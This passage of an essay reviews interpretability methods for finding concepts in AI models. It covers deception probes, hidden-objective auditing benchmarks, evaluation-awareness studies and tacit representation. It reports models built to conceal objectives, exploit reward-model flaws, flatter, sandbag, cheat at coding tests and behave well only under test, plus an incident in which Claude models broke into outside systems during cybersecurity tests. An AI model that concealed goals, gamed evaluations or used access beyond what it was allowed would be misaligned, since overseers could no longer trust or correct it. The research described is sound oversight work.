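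A better dictionary might close the rest of the gap. But harmful intent may be a loose category whose boundary depends on the labeler's judgment, rather than a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, as the researchers had assumed. In that case, even a perfect dictionary of the model's basic features might have no short list of latents for it. A linear probe doesn't need such a list because it can add up many weak clues, much as Rosch and Mervis's family-resemblance scores do. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining gap is due to an imperfect dictionary or to the nature of the concept.

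The dictionary did reveal an unexpected flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison, which presumably helped the ordinary probe on new prompts too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws about as well, and that adding latents to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve performance.

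The interpretability company Goodfire objects that such tests may underestimate dictionaries because they mostly use clean labels and similar data for training and testing. But Google DeepMind's test did change the data, and the latents did worst on the new prompts.

### Deception

Deception probes are often nearly perfect on the kind of lie used to train them and poor on other kinds. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to detect lies by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The detectors received the question and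 the answer but not the instructions.

Access to the model's activations helped the detector a great deal. Its average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no activations, 0.92 with only 100 examples and the activations from one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Goyal, Cen and Ho then tested the detectors on other kinds of lie, in which a model denied knowing something after the user revealed a harmful purpose, changed its usual answer under similar pressure, or claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For the changed answers, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Beyond about 560 examples, adding more of the original lies usually slightly lowered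 the scores on the new kinds.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. In support of this, Llama's detectors lost the least performance on lies about self-description, some of which also followed such an instruction.

The model may still have a common representation of deception despite a failure like this. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in role-play scenarios that invited deception. They then tested it on other datasets, including reports about insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

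| How they trained the probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| On role-play, using all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| On role-play, using directions chosen with labelled examples from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| On role-play, using directions chosen by a language model without new data | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| On the new dataset itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row could reflect clues specific to each dataset, so the second row is more informative. Yoo and Skapars started from the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. They used the new examples only to choose about 15 of these directions, and still fitted the probe's weights to the role-play. The same weights worked in both settings, so the model must represent something that distinguishes deceptive from honest answers in both. The original probe had given too much weight to other directions.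 This doesn't prove that the model is representing deception, because Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the model uses what the probe found.

In practice, nobody would have labelled examples of an unexpected kind of deception. The third row shows the results when a language model looked at the examples at either end of each direction and judged which contrasts would carry over to new settings. This closed 78% of the gap between the first two rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging.

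Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the labels are a more basic obstacle. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum. A model that lies in a role-play may only be following instructions, and one that contradicts an earlier statement may do so because something in the prompt changed its beliefs.

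To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the model believes and wants, which is much of what they hoped to learn from a detector. They can get some evidence by changing the situation and checking whether the model adapts to what its target would believe. But neither the instructed lies nor the role-play answers in these two studies clearly count as strategic deception, so a detector with a perfect score on either might still miss a model that deceived people for its own reasons.

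### Sycophancy and hidden objectives

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving a model a hidden objective themselves. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model that exploited flaws in reward models (the networks that score answers during training) and concealed this. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange text with the model, did not. Because the successful teams could search the training data, the result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

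In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on documents describing about fifty supposed flaws in reward models, such as rewarding film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. The model learned to exploit even the flaws they left out of the next stage of training. After they also trained it to conceal its objective, an automated questioner almost never got it to reveal that objective.

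They then examined the 20 latents that were most active where the chat format marks the model's turn. One was active on the words with which the model exploited a flaw, such as a film recommendation, a country's population in brackets or a call to vote. This latent was also active on the documents that described the flaws.

This latent would have been easy to overlook in a list of labels, because its label would describe what activated it before training gave it a new role. In the original Llama model, that was mainly technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, but also text about machine learning. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues knew the objective in advance, and are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that didn't know it.

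In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator that did not know the behaviour could chat with the version it was testing and use one extra tool at a time. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

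With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the target produced false confessions of faults, which created false leads. The benchmark did not test trained probes or circuit analysis.

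Flattery could be detected without internal evidence because it appeared in ordinary answers. The investigator found deference to mistaken users in 17 of 64 runs by chatting with the target, but in 41 when it could read longer conversations between the target and another auditing system. Templeton and colleagues' latent for sycophantic praise shows that a model can represent flattery, but observing how a model treats people is a more direct test of whether it flatters them.

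Internal tools helped with some other behaviours. In one set of models, chat revealed a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. Dictionary features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about policy and found the bias in 8 runs. Activation oracles, which describe activations in sentences, raised this to 14, and the best text-based tools raised it to 15.

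No internal tool helped the investigator find that some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The dictionary and the oracles read activations from 50 general questions, which probably didn't trigger this behaviour. Another tool had the target model write the user's side of the conversation. The invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed this up, finding the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

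The investigator sometimes missed a behavior even when the dictionary showed a relevant feature. One model cheated at programming by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The dictionary showed features for the format of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the cheating.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that can recognise a test could behave well only in tests. In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add notes about data types to its Python code when it recognised an evaluation, but not in normal use. They then steered it along a direction calculated from the model before this training. The steered model wrote code as it would in normal use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. This is good evidence that the direction affects how the model treats its situation, although the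 researchers had planted the habit themselves.

Anthropic looked for the concept of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in September 2025. It found dictionary features related to fake or suspicious content that became more active during training. Suppressing the model's representations of being tested made it misbehave more often in some scenarios, so its good behaviour in those scenarios depended partly on recognising that they were tests.

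Anthropic also used natural-language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. This method does not require researchers to choose a concept in advance. Anthropic's account on its Transformer Circuits Thread takes many of its examples from the model's pre-release safety assessment. The autoencoders' descriptions included the model's inferences about users, such as their gender or occupation. Researchers checked the main examples by using other interpretability methods, altering prompts and examining the training data. Through these checks, they traced the model's unexpected Russian answers to badly translated training examples.

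Later in 2026, Anthropic had to investigate real harm caused by Claude models, which had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that there were seven runs in four incidents and that the assessment relied on resampling the transcripts, tests outside the original context and analysis of activations. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an AI evaluation group, for an independent investigation with access to transcripts and employees.

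A probe or latent for the concept of a simulation could not have settled whether the models believed they were in one. The instructions mentioned a simulation, so the concept would probably have been active whether or not a model believed the instructions. This is Chalmers's distinction between having a concept and having an attitude to a proposition. Researchers can test the belief more directly by changing the evidence in a transcript and letting the model continue, which requires no access to its internal states.

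### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Dictionaries and natural-language descriptions, unlike probes, can reveal a concept for which nobody has collected examples, as happened with the question-mark latent and the Russian answers. Circuit analysis can too, if it turns up an unexpected step between a prompt and an answer. With all three methods, someone still has to notice the result among many others and understand why it matters.

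Comparing two versions of a model can narrow the search. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount that Julian Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent the differences between a model's activations before and after extra training. The agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than it could by prompting the model. Like the differential view, this method relies on contrasts, but between models rather than concepts. Training on a narrow subject may leave unusually clear traces, so the method might work less well for a goal that develops gradually.

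### Concepts without a human word

Some concepts may be missing from every list of labels because people have no word for them. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They did this without labels, by comparing the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with one it had considered and rated worse, and searching for a direction along which the chosen line scored higher.

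They kept a direction only if it passed two further tests. A weaker version of the network had to learn the concept from example positions, and the concept had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Four leading grandmasters then studied example positions with AlphaZero's choices, and afterwards did better on new positions that used the same concepts. Four players are a small sample, and practice may explain some of the improvement. But the study suggests that typical examples can convey a concept that has no name, an approach that fits prototype theory.

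Automatic labelling tends to hide unfamiliar concepts in language models. It describes every latent in existing words, then gives a low interpretability score to latents that those words don't fit well. A researcher who keeps only high-scoring latents will discard the unfamiliar ones. Similarity comparisons don't need words, so they could show that two models group the same unfamiliar cases together. People would still have to work out what those cases have in common.

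John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people coin new words for these concepts. They add a word to a model's vocabulary and train only that word's vector on examples of the concept. In one demonstration, a new word controlled the length of the model's answers. In later work, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain the new words, then replaced each new word in a prompt with its explanation to test whether the effect was the same. Some explanations contained ordinary words that seemed unrelated to the concept but had a similar effect on the model.

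So far, these words have mostly named things that people could already describe, such as flattery or short answers. To name something unfamiliar, researchers would first need examples of it, perhaps from a search like Schut's or from a latent that is hard to label.

Whether a method has found a concept depends on the definition. *Concept Component Analysis* counts only variables that humans can interpret, while Barez and colleagues allow concepts with no human name. The AlphaZero directions suggest that the stricter definition is hard to apply, because a concept that nobody can interpret today may become interpretable after study.

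### Concepts that no internal state represents

Dennett's chess program seems to think that it should get its queen out early, although none of its rules says so. This could happen if a program simply chose whichever move gave its pieces the most squares to go to. After each side has moved its king's pawn forward two squares, White's queen has 4 possible moves. On h5, it would have 13. Moving the king's bishop to its best square raises the bishop's count only from 5 to 9. The program would therefore bring out the queen, but it would represent only the number of available moves.

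Philosophers call this tacit representation. A dictionary of the program's internal states could correctly list a count of moves and still contain nothing about early queen attacks. A probe might do worse, because it could predict the queen's moves from the counts, making it look as if the program had a state that represents the policy. Circuit analysis could explain the pattern by tracing each queen move back to the count, but a researcher would probably have to notice the pattern in the program's games first.

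The same could be true of deception or goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda compare them to discovered attacks in chess, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program might often make such attacks but arrive at each one through a separate search of possible moves, with no shared state for a detector to find. They offer the example to show that this is possible, and don't think language models are likely to work in exactly this way. They also point out that animals act in ways that spread their genes without thinking about that goal.

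The best evidence for a tacit concept is behaviour across many different situations. Dennett would also look at behaviour, since he holds that a system has a belief or goal if treating it as having one reliably predicts what it does. The chess program may have a policy about its queen if concepts are abilities or dispositions, but not if they are internal states. Methods that search only for internal states will miss such a policy.

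### Theory, data or training?

If a method misses a concept but the same kind of method finds it with better examples or training, the theory behind the method was not the problem. The theory is a better explanation for the miss when the method searches for the wrong sort of thing, so that no amount of data would help.

| What the method missed | What found it, or could | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
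| Deceptive reports, using a probe trained on role-play | The same probe limited to better directions | Training examples |
| Harmful intent, using a few latents | More training on chat data, which closed half the gap | Dictionary training, and perhaps theory |
| Favourable treatment of Anthropic researchers, using activations | Conversations in which the behaviour could appear | Choice of prompts |
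| AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, using human labels | Example positions | A theory that requires human words |
| The chess program's queen policy, using internal states | Its moves in many positions | A theory that requires an internal state |

The evidence that practical causes matter more is the size of their effects in comparisons where the theory of concepts stayed the same. Choosing better directions raised Yoo and Skapars's score for insider trading by 0.22. In AuditBench, generating texts automatically raised one tool's success rate from about 35% to 58%, although both versions gave the investigator the same kind of access. How the researchers trained the target models mattered even more. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest.

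In Goyal and colleagues' study, giving the detector more computing power made little difference, and adding more data of the same kind sometimes made it worse. The variety of the examples seems to matter more than their number. To detect deception, researchers need lies with different motives, subjects and victims, and honest answers with the same superficial clues.

However, choosing those examples is not purely a practical matter. Researchers who collect lies have to decide whether a reflex or a role-play counts, and they can't settle that with better equipment. This is a question about what deception is, and an atomist and a prototype theorist could give the same answer to it, so it doesn't show that the choice between theories of concepts matters.

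The way researchers build their tests also favours practical explanations in this comparison. Researchers described each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench before training the models, and someone labelled every prompt in the test for harmful intent. A method can't score worse on such tests for missing a concept that nobody can describe, so the tests would reveal few of these failures even if they were common.
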